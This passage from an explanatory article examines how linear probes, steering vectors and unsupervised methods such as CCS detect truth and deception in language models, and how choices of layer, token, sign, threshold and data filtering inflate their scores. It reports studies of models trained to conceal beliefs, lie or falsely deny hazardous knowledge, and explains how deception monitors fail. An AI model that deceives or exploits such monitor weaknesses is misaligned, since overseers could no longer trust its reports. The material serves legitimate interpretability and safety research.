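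Pairing consistency is less informative here than it is for words because the researcher created the similarity within each pair. The model learned the overlap between the vectors for Paris and France, whereas the two prompts about whales overlap because the researcher used the same sentence in both. A high score therefore shows that the instruction shifts the activations in a consistent direction, but not whether that direction represents honesty or the instruction's wording. A score near 0.5 would be more informative because it would be evidence against any common shift.

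### Evidence that wording alone produces parallel offsets

Ordinary changes of wording give nearly parallel offsets in practice. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) examined sentences that differed only in their subject, using ModernBERT, a model that turns text into vectors. The offsets between matching sentence pairs had a mean cosine of 0.89. Swapping one noun for another was enough to produce this regularity, so it doesn't show that the model has a special direction for a concept as abstract as honesty.

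The direction of the shift also depends on how the researcher writes the prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model. They used seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or an answer already filled in. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosines ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because with several hundred examples, repeated samples of one prompt type gave vectors with cosines above 0.99. Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers recorded the model's activations just before the answer for some prompt types and just after it for others.

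Consistency still helps predict whether steering will work. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine between each offset and the average offset, and found that behaviours with higher values were easier to steer and had fewer cases where steering backfired. But consistency doesn't show what the vector represents. Braun (2026) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the mean cosine depends on how the activations are paired, but the steering vector doesn't. Re-pairing the prompts could therefore lower the measured agreement considerably without changing the vector's effect on the model.

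Cosines with the average also need a different baseline from cosines between pairs of offsets, because each offset contributes to the average. Fournier and colleagues derived the relation

mean cosine with the average = √(1/N + OCS × (N − 1)/N)

The formula gives 0.14 instead of 0 for 50 unrelated offsets, and 0.06 for 250, the number Braun and colleagues used. It also makes weak agreement look stronger. With 50 pairs, it raises the concentration for dictionary relations from 0.031 to 0.22.

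### Comparing honesty with unrelated instructions

Adding more statements won't resolve the ambiguity if the same two instructions precede all of them. When two labels agree on every training example, the training data can't determine which of them a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026) calls this problem perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In the honesty pairs, "the model is being dishonest" and "the prompt contains the word 'deceptive'" are two such labels. Von Klinski and colleagues found that the system prompt alone predicts the label in the training data of several existing lie detectors.

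Jayabahu demonstrated the problem with a game in which a model should tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer therefore always match with allies and differ with rivals. A probe trained only on allies to read the true bit from Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, which means it detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly (AUROC 0.994). A probe trained on both allies and rivals read the true bit perfectly. It also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the two labels, but it does show that the true bit was still readable.

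The honesty result still needs a comparison with unrelated instruction pairs. A researcher could put the same statements after pairs such as "a cheerful person" and "a gloomy person", and compute the average offset for each pair. These offsets should also have high pairing consistency, so comparing their directions would be more informative than comparing their scores. If the shift represents honesty, the average offsets from two differently worded honesty pairs should be closer in direction to each other than to the offsets from unrelated pairs. Some of the unrelated pairs should contrast a flattering description with an unflattering one, such as "kind" and "cruel", because "honest" and "deceptive" differ in that way too.

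In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind for risk-taking, and the supposed risk direction failed it. They used a card game in which turning over more cards increases both the reward and the risk. One pair of instructions told the model to take or avoid risks, and included the words "Flip as many cards as possible". A second pair described an intention to seek gains or avoid losses. The control pair told the model to turn over many or few cards, without mentioning risk.

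In all four models that Kocielnik and colleagues tested, the direction from the first risk pair was closer to the control direction (cosines of 0.24 to 0.45) than to the direction from the second risk pair (0.10 to 0.38). Steering with the control direction also changed the model's choices in the card game more than steering with the first risk direction did. When the researchers then removed twelve such control directions, the vectors built from risk instructions kept only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, while those built from the model's own choices in the game kept 74 per cent.

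This may overstate the confound. Players take risks in this game by turning over many cards, so removing "many cards" may also remove part of the concept. An honesty experiment would have the same problem if a control instruction also changed how truthful the model intended to be. Controls such as "cheerful" and "gloomy" are less likely to do this, but they control for fewer of the differences between honest and dishonest instructions.

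## How do filtering and selection inflate a probe's score?

Researchers who use word analogies as evidence of social bias choose which questions to ask and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues reran the analogies in a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. For the published example "Christian is to familial as Muslim is to warzone", "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average in the rerun, far behind "familial", "domestic" and "marital". Two other published answers had average ranks of 212 and 61. The original ranks may have been better, because the paper didn't make clear which formula was used, so Nissim and colleagues tried three and reported the closest match. But in an earlier version of the paper, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally asked the questions backwards and still found answers that seemed to confirm the bias by looking further down the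 list.

Cut-offs can also change the result. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched only the 50,000 most common words and required the two words in a pair to lie within a set distance of each other. With these settings, "man is to doctor as woman is to" returns "midwife". Raising the vocabulary limit to 100,000 changes the answer to "gynecologist", which was word number 51,839. A stricter distance limit gives "nurse" or "doctors". These questions have no established correct answer, so the data can't be used to determine which settings are right.

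A researcher testing a probe decides which examples to keep, which tokens and layer to read, which end of the direction counts as positive, and often where to set a threshold. These choices inflate the probe's score if the researcher makes them after seeing the results on the test examples, but not if they rest on a reason stated in advance or on separate data.

### Which examples stay in the test

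If a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, a model can't lie about a fact it doesn't know. Researchers therefore have good reason to drop questions the model gets wrong, since otherwise they would count honest mistakes as lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and discarded the question if the model's default answer was factually wrong.

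Some filters go further and select for clarity. Von Klinski and colleagues had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether the answers plainly contradicted the facts. They told it to reject hedged answers, like those containing "according to". They kept a question only if the answers of all three tested models passed. Human review and balancing then cut the set from 1,630 questions to 1,486. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but the falsehoods that remain are the most blatant ones.

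AUROC is an average over pairs of examples, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a probe scores 0.86 on clear lies and 0.50 on hedged ones, and 30 per cent of the lies are hedged. Its overall AUROC is

0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.75

Dropping the hedged lies raises the score to 0.86 without any change to the probe. That score is correct for clear lies but would be misleading as an estimate for a deployed model, whose lies may well be hedged.

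A filter favours a detector when both rely on the same information. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour or belief, and verified the belief in each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A detector that read this reasoning scored 0.82 in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers. The other three detectors, including two activation probes, scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues warn that their verification favoured the detector that read the reasoning. It would have excluded any model that held a hidden belief but never wrote it down.

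In the extreme case, the labels come from the scores themselves. If a researcher projects requests onto a direction and labels the top half "harmful", that direction has an AUROC of 1 whatever it represents. An early version of a forum post about refusal directions used a self-referential AUROC that gave 1.0 even for random vectors. The corrected AUROC, which compared each of nine models' rankings with the consensus of the other eight, averaged 0.963. This comparison is not circular, but it measures agreement between models, and their rankings could match while having little to do with harm.

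### Which tokens the probe reads

A response contains many tokens, and the researcher has to turn their activations into one score. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that some deception-probe studies use only the final token and others use the whole response, and that researchers often publish a single configuration without testing alternatives. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the usual choice of the last token because this choice assumes that the model still represents the truth of "Boston is in the US" at the full stop.

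Some choices of token have a clear justification. Natarajan and colleagues wanted their probes to detect an intention to deceive, not whether a statement was false, so they left out the last five tokens of each training statement. The remaining text included "The blue whale is the" but not the word that made the sentence true or false. A choice of token leaks the label if the text at that position gives it away, for example if the token is the word "dishonest" in the instruction.

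In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested truthfulness probes on true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions. To measure how much the scoring method matters, they compared three ways of scoring the same answers.

| Scoring method, AUROC on held-out answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
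| Average over the answer's tokens | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.906 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

The bottom row doesn't show that taking the highest-scoring token is a bad method, because Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction to last-token activations before applying it to every token. They did not test a direction fitted to all the tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained a network to detect false or invented answers, and taking the maximum beat averaging in all twelve comparisons. No rule is best everywhere, so a researcher who tries several on the test data will usually find one that looks better than the rest.

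Even a large difference between methods may have a trivial cause. In the submitted version of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes that averaged over tokens scored near chance because of rounding. Each prediction depended on a difference of about 1 between two class scores in the thousands, but at that size the number format could only represent values 8 to 16 apart.

### Which layer the probe reads

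Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the truthfulness test at ten depths. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.89 one eighth of the way through the models and 0.94 to 0.97 from three eighths onwards. Choosing among middle and late layers therefore affected AUROC less than choosing between the last token and the highest-scoring token.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of layer explained 2.7 per cent of the variance in the probes' scores and the choice of tokens explained 0.6 per cent, both far less than the wording of the training prompts. In a larger model, the figures were 5.8 and 0.3 per cent. These percentages depend on which layers and tokens were compared. The first experiment included only layers 20, 25 and 31, and adding an early layer would probably have increased the variance explained by layer choice.

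Held-out examples from the training data may be too easy to show which layer is best for a probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on similar sentences. But on sentences with "not", those from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence, but a validation set without negations couldn't have shown that they were better.

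Von Klinski and colleagues had a similar problem with their rule for choosing layers, which was to take the earliest layer at which each probe reached its best score on held-out training data. This was a middle layer for most probes, but it was layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two probes designed by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. One of these two was trained on honest and dishonest instructions, whose wording probably differs enough to separate them even at an early layer. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate set of deceptive role-play, and noted that this matched the original procedure.

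| Probe, AUROC on role-played answers | Layer chosen on its own validation data | Layer chosen on the role-play set |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.645 (layer 4) | 0.862 (layer 22) |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.470 (layer 5) | 0.196 (layer 36) |

This choice of layer used labelled role-play examples from outside the two probes' training data, which the rule for the other probes did not allow. Von Klinski and colleagues call this an advantage. It doesn't leak the test labels, because the role-play set was separate from the test set, but the method that scored 0.862 needs both the instruction pairs and a labelled role-play set. The second probe did much worse than chance at its new layer, so a layer that suits one kind of role-play may not suit another.

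Splitting contrast pairs between training and test data can also distort a probe's score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a random split often put one member of a pair in the training data and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test data. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. Keeping pairs together raised it to 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88. The leak lowered the score in this case, but it would still have misled anyone using that score to choose a layer.

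### The best of 400 useless probes

Suppose a probe carries no information, and a researcher tests it on n₁ positive and n₂ negative examples. Its AUROC averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

With 50 examples per class, this is √(101/30,000) = 0.058. Now suppose the researcher tries 40 layers and ten token positions and reports the best of the 400 results. The largest of 400 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best AUROC is

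0.5 + 2.97 × 0.058 = 0.67

For a single probe chosen in advance, a score this high would occur by chance only about once in 700 tests.

| Independent candidates tried | Expected best, 25 per class | Expected best, 50 per class | Expected best, 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 400 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Larger test sets reduce inflation from selection much more than shorter lists of candidate probes do. With 500 test examples per class, even the best of 2,000 useless probes looks weak.

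Scores from real layers are not independent, because each layer adds an update to the activation it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore usually give similar scores, and chance tends to raise or lower those scores together. If every pair of candidates has correlation ρ, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the best of 400 candidates scores about 0.55, compared with 0.67 if they were independent. Distant layers and different token positions are less correlated, so the real figure should usually lie between the two.

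A separate selection set removes the bias. The researcher picks the best-scoring probe on that set and reports its score on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to independent examples, so a useless probe averages 0.5 on the second set however many probes it was chosen from. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on 3,000 examples whose prompts and questions did not appear in the test set. This is stricter than a random split, which would have let a detector benefit from familiar prompts.

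Researchers with little data can use nested cross-validation. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied it to 444 programming tasks. In each of 50 splits, the procedure selected a layer using only the training part and then computed AUROC on the test part, which averaged 0.881 across splits. It selected layer 30 in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13, as one would expect if neighbouring layers are about equally good.

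Choosing a probe's layer on the test data inflates its score by amounts that vary widely. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and found that the best layer's accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than that of the properly selected layer, depending on the task. For models of brain recordings, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In nine of 36 cases, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's output only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness probes on 2,938 held-out answers and found that choosing the layer on separate data changed almost nothing. Layer selection is therefore unlikely to explain an AUROC of 0.96 on thousands of examples, but it could plausibly explain one of 0.67 on a hundred.

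Selection can also favour one side of a comparison. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose their layer, probe type and token averaging by how well probes transferred among five kinds of truth, such as empirical and logical. They then reported good transfer among these five and poor transfer to sycophantic lies. Most kinds had about 1,200 examples, so luck can't have added much to the good scores. But they chose the settings to suit those five kinds, and other settings might have narrowed the gap.

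Natarajan and colleagues reported results both with and without selection on the test data. Their default probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets, and the probe that did best on separate validation examples averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, which they call a post-hoc ceiling. Part of the difference arises because some probes suit some datasets better. When they split each dataset in half, the best of 16 probes on one half was also the best on the other in 45 per cent of cases, against 6 per cent expected by chance. This check compares only the probes' rankings, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain in AUROC would remain on new data.

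Reporting the best layer's score is legitimate if the score is labeled accurately. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes its best-layer AUROC as the strongest decodable signal, not as the performance of a method for choosing layers. It recommends using a small calibration set to choose the layer before deployment.

A shuffled-label control has to repeat the whole search for each shuffle. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) used a similar control, which shuffled scores instead of labels, to test a claim about attention heads. Four heads that mattered for a task were all among the 38 heads, out of 192, that scored highest for copying text. The probability of this happening by chance was 0.0013. When each shuffle could pick the best of three measures and three cut-offs, the probability rose about tenfold to 0.0133, which was still significant.

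### Which end of the direction means deception

A direction from PCA needs a sign, and even a direction with an obvious sign may work better reversed. For example, according to von Klinski and colleagues, the designers of the probe built from "Are you being deceptive?" reversed its expected sign because of their empirical results. On the role-played answers in the table above, the reversed probe had an AUROC of 0.196, and the expected sign would have given 0.804. On another version of the same test, the reversed probe scored 0.655, so the expected sign would have scored lower.

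When probes are pure noise, choosing the sign on the test data raises the expected AUROC only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55 for a single probe and from 0.67 to 0.68 for the best of 400. It raises the score much more when a probe is consistently wrong, as results from Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) show. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, they trained logistic regression probes on one set of lies and tested them on four others, at two depths of a 24-billion-parameter model. The last two columns of the table show the scores they would have gotten by picking the best option for each test after seeing the results.

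| Type of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Better depth | Better depth and sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
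| Average | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

At either depth, the probe is slightly worse than guessing on average. Two choices per test make it look like a useful lie detector. Moustafa and colleagues instead fixed both depths in advance and reported the scores near 0.13 as a finding that probes trained on plain lies can point the wrong way when a model falsely denies dangerous knowledge. A deployed monitor would need to know the type of lie beforehand to get the scores in the last column.

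Researchers can legitimately choose a direction's sign using just one labelled set, as long as they then keep it fixed for every test. If the sign has to change between tests, the direction doesn't represent deception in general.

### Where the alarm goes off

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, but a monitor also needs a threshold. Cooney and colleagues replicated a deception probe with a reported detection rate of at least 96 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold, and the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent after they corrected it. The correction didn't change the ranking, so the problem could not have shown up in the AUROC.

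Setting the threshold on the test data makes false alarms look rarer than they are. If a researcher places it just above the highest score among 50 honest test answers, the measured false-alarm rate is zero. But a new honest answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51, so it has a 1/51 chance, or about 2 per cent, of exceeding the threshold. Reducing the expected rate to 1 per cent this way requires 99 honest answers, and estimating the rate reliably requires many more.

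A fixed threshold avoids that bias, but it may not suit new data. Moustafa and colleagues used a probability threshold of 0.5 throughout. On the multiple-choice lies, their difference-of-means probe at 20 per cent depth had an AUROC of 0.62 but caught none of the lies. The logistic regression probe at 66 per cent depth caught 76 per cent of them, but its AUROC was only 0.31, so it probably flagged an even larger share of the honest answers. A detection rate without a false-alarm rate therefore doesn't show how well a probe separates lies from honest answers.

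Thresholds also affect the labels when a language model acts as judge. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same responses with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold. The share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to decide when to steer a model towards "I don't know", and tested how far one of their conclusions depended on the probe's threshold. To pass, the method had to keep at least 80 per cent of the extra abstentions on questions the model was likely to get wrong, and at most half of the unnecessary ones. They set the threshold from training data and later recalculated the results for six others. Llama and Gemma failed at every threshold. Qwen passed at the original threshold and at three of the six alternatives, so only Qwen's result depended on the choice of threshold.

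## Do truth and honesty directions hold up?

A truth probe can score well without detecting truth, because other features correlate with truth in most collections of statements. Large test sets and separate data for choosing the layer make a lucky score less likely, but they don't solve this problem. An influential early method tried to avoid it by using no labels. Later researchers used labels again but chose statements in which truth varies independently of the features that usually accompany it.

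### A search for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would still work when people can't tell which answers are right, or when a model has learned to say what its raters like to hear. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question:

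1. Write each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at the last token.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every h⁺ and the average "No" activation from every h⁻.
3. Train a probe p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to minimise the average over all questions of [p(h⁺) − (1 − p(h⁻))]² + min{p(h⁺), p(h⁻)}².
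4. Answer "Yes" if the average of p(h⁺) and 1 − p(h⁻) is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe that always gave 0.5 would have a loss of zero.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Probes trained on one dataset often worked on another, even when the task changed from judging film reviews to answering general questions.

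When prompts began with several wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model may have knowledge it doesn't express, or the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues note that prefixes with correct answers had much the same effect on the model, which favours the second explanation.

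### What subtracting the averages leaves behind

Step 2 removes a nuisance direction. The activations for "Yes" and "No" differ mainly because the last word differs, and CCS would otherwise find that difference. To see what remains, write the offset for question i as

h_i⁺ − h_i⁻ = u + t_i v + s_i z + noise

Here u is the constant effect of the last word. The number t_i is 1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is correct, and v is the direction that truth adds. The number s_i, also 1 or −1, encodes another property of the question, which has its own direction z. If both properties are balanced, the average offset is u, and subtracting the averages leaves t_i v + s_i z + noise.

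This step doesn't use truth labels, so unlike linear discriminant analysis, it can't create a separation between true and false answers. But it removes only what is the same for every question. If the two properties are uncorrelated, the directions are at right angles and the noise is small, PCA on the remaining offsets finds whichever of v and z is longer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point about CCS, which removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, even though the next most prominent may not be knowledge.

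CCS was supposed to avoid this through its consistency rule, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the rule doesn't favour truth. For any yes-no property f of the questions, with values 1 and 0, setting p(h⁺) = f and p(h⁻) = 1 − f makes the first term of the loss (f − f)² = 0. The second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training would find it. However, when there are fewer training activations than dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labels on them.

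Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether the method would find a property they had planted. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, about the sentiment of film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent. PCA, a clustering method and many of the 50 CCS runs sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and some of the CCS runs did so perfectly.

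The same random word appears in both versions of a question, so its direct effect cancels in the offset, but its effect on the difference between the two answers does not. If that difference is u_B after "Banana" and u_S after "Shed", subtracting the average leaves (u_B − u_S)/2 for one group and the negative of that for the other. This remainder is the term s_i z in the formula. Subtracting a separate average for each word would remove it, but the researcher would have to know that the word mattered.

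A more natural version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the methods found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. In an instruction-tuned model, Alice had to repeat the opinion several times before the effect was as clear. Even so, the experiments show that when CCS finds truth in a dataset, it does so because truth happens to be prominent there. A supervised probe still worked in these experiments, so the added words had not erased the information about sentiment.

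### Random probes and orthogonal probes

CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. With 400 test questions, this raises a useless probe's expected accuracy from 50 to about 52 per cent. A 2023 audit posted on a research forum compared CCS with random linear probes scored the same way. The random probes averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some of the easier datasets.

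Choosing the sign can't account for most of that, but a simple model can. Step 4 answers "Yes" exactly when w · (h⁺ − h⁻) is positive, so only the offsets matter. Suppose that truth accounts for a share s of their average squared length and that the rest is noise spread over many dimensions. A random probe then has an expected accuracy of

1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

which is 53 per cent if s is 0.01, 60 per cent if it is 0.1, and exactly 75 per cent if it is 0.5. High scores from random probes are therefore evidence that truth, or something closely correlated with it, dominates these offsets. They also mean that a CCS probe with 80 per cent accuracy on such a dataset has found little that a random direction would have missed. The trained probes in the audit did clearly better than the random ones.

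The auditor also trained a series of 20 CCS probes, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, removing the first probe's direction lowered accuracy from 92 to 91 per cent. So CCS does not identify a unique truth direction, though 20 orthogonal probes don't imply 20 kinds of truth. If true and false examples differ by (1, 1) with little noise, the orthogonal probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both detect the same difference.

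Removing the difference of means, by contrast, reduced every probe to about 50 per cent. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant. Projecting out the difference of means makes the averages equal, so it would defeat a linear probe for any two classes, including "Banana" and "Shed". The result therefore doesn't show that the difference of means is the one true direction.

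The audit also casts doubt on whether CCS's accuracy comes from its consistency rule. On new questions, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 every time (0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2). The probes often called both versions of a question true or both false, and got the answer right because the error on one side was smaller. This fits Burns and colleagues' own results, in which a PCA variant with no consistency rule scored 70.1 per cent, only 1.1 points below CCS.

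### Truth in controlled statements

Marks and Tegmark used labels, but they wrote simple statements from templates so that they knew what else varied. The statements covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons between numbers. They also balanced the city statements so that each country appeared about as often in false statements as in true ones, which meant that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than false.

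To choose where to read the activations, the researchers copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement and looked for the places where this changed the model's true-or-false answer. One such place was the full stop at the end of the statement. They didn't pick the layer by its probe accuracy, so the inflation that comes from reporting the best of many scores is unlikely to explain their results.

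Probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about Spanish translations in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. The two topics share almost no content words, so this result is much stronger evidence than a high score on held-out sentences from the same template. It rules out overfitting and topic-specific vocabulary as the main explanation.

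True sentences also tend to be more probable, so Marks and Tegmark checked whether the probes were just tracking probability. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of a statement correlated with its log probability at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. Adding "not" made these correlations negative (−0.63 and −0.89), because "The city of Paris is not in" still makes "France" the most likely country. A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth were negatively correlated. Truth probes whose training data included negations did not fail in this way, so they can't be tracking probability alone.

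The interventions separate the two less well. Marks and Tegmark added or subtracted each difference-of-means direction while the model judged Spanish translations. They scored the effect on a scale where 1 means a complete switch in the model's judgment.

| Training data for the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
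| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 70B model, the likelihood direction was more effective than three of the four truth directions at making the model treat false statements as true. It was much less effective at making the model treat true statements as false, which is better evidence that the truth directions represent more than likelihood. But every intervention used the unnegated Spanish statements, where truth and probability almost coincide. Repeating the experiment on the negated statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would distinguish truth from probability, because a probability direction should then shift the model's judgment away from the intended answer.

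### Why "not" reverses a probe

Earlier probes had already done poorly on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks on LLaMA-30B's activations for ordinary statements on several topics. At the three layers they tested, accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 per cent on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts to between 53 and 60 per cent.

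Levinstein and Herrmann also ran CCS on pairs of statements and their negations. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect "not", even though they had subtracted each group's average activation. For a linear probe, that subtraction makes the average of w · h + b the same in both groups, but this probe had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which can also exploit differences in the shape of the two clusters.

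Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure of supervised probes with two directions instead of one. In a simplified form of their account, a statement's activation contains

τ g + τ q r

where τ is 1 for true and −1 for false statements, and q is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. The direction g is general truth, and r is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along g + r. On negated statements, true and false differ along g − r. The dot product of these two vectors is

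(g + r) · (g − r) = ‖g‖² − ‖r‖²

The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than r, fails if they are equally long, and gives reversed answers if r is longer. If g and r are at right angles, the cosine between the two truth directions is −0.6 when r is twice as long as g and 0.6 when r is half as long. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels r and leaves g.

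For simple statements, τq is 1 when the things named belong together and −1 when they don't, whatever the sentence asserts about them. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both score 1. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that "close association" could mislead a truth probe, and it is the closest parallel here to the proximity that inflated analogy scores. A probe trained only on affirmative statements about cities could do well by detecting that Paris and France go together.

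The balance between the two directions changes across layers. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and the general direction only about 10 per cent. If these shares are proportional to ‖r‖² and ‖g‖², the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements have a cosine of −0.58, which fits the reversed scores they found in early layers. By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth axes for statements about cities and for their negations first pointed in opposite directions, then lay at right angles and finally aligned.

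*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that the affirmative and general truth directions grow closer as models become more capable, and that the two-direction probe then behaves much like a plain difference of means. The need for a second direction may therefore come partly from studying weaker models and early layers.

Bürger and colleagues' probe classified 94 per cent of simple statements correctly and, according to the summary of *Truth is Universal*, worked on new topics and sentence types. When asked on a forum whether the general direction might be a mixture of several features, Bürger replied that they could not rule this out because nobody can test every change in the data. Ying and colleagues argue that a model has a range of truth directions, from fully general to limited to one domain. If so, a successful transfer test shows only that a direction is general enough for the domains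 tested.

### Consistency between opposite statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, built negation into the evaluation of CCS itself. They paired harmful statements about social groups and other sensitive topics with safe ones, often by adding or removing "not". Each statement appeared with "Yes" and with "No", which gave four probe readings per pair. A consistent probe should treat agreement with the safe statement like disagreement with the harmful one. Their contradiction index measures departures from this:

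p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

The index is 0 for a perfectly consistent and confident probe, and 0.5 for one that always outputs 0.5. In larger models, the median was 0.41 across the layers where the CCS probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75 per cent accuracy. That is much closer to 0.5 than to 0, so even in these layers the probe's outputs were weak or contradictory.

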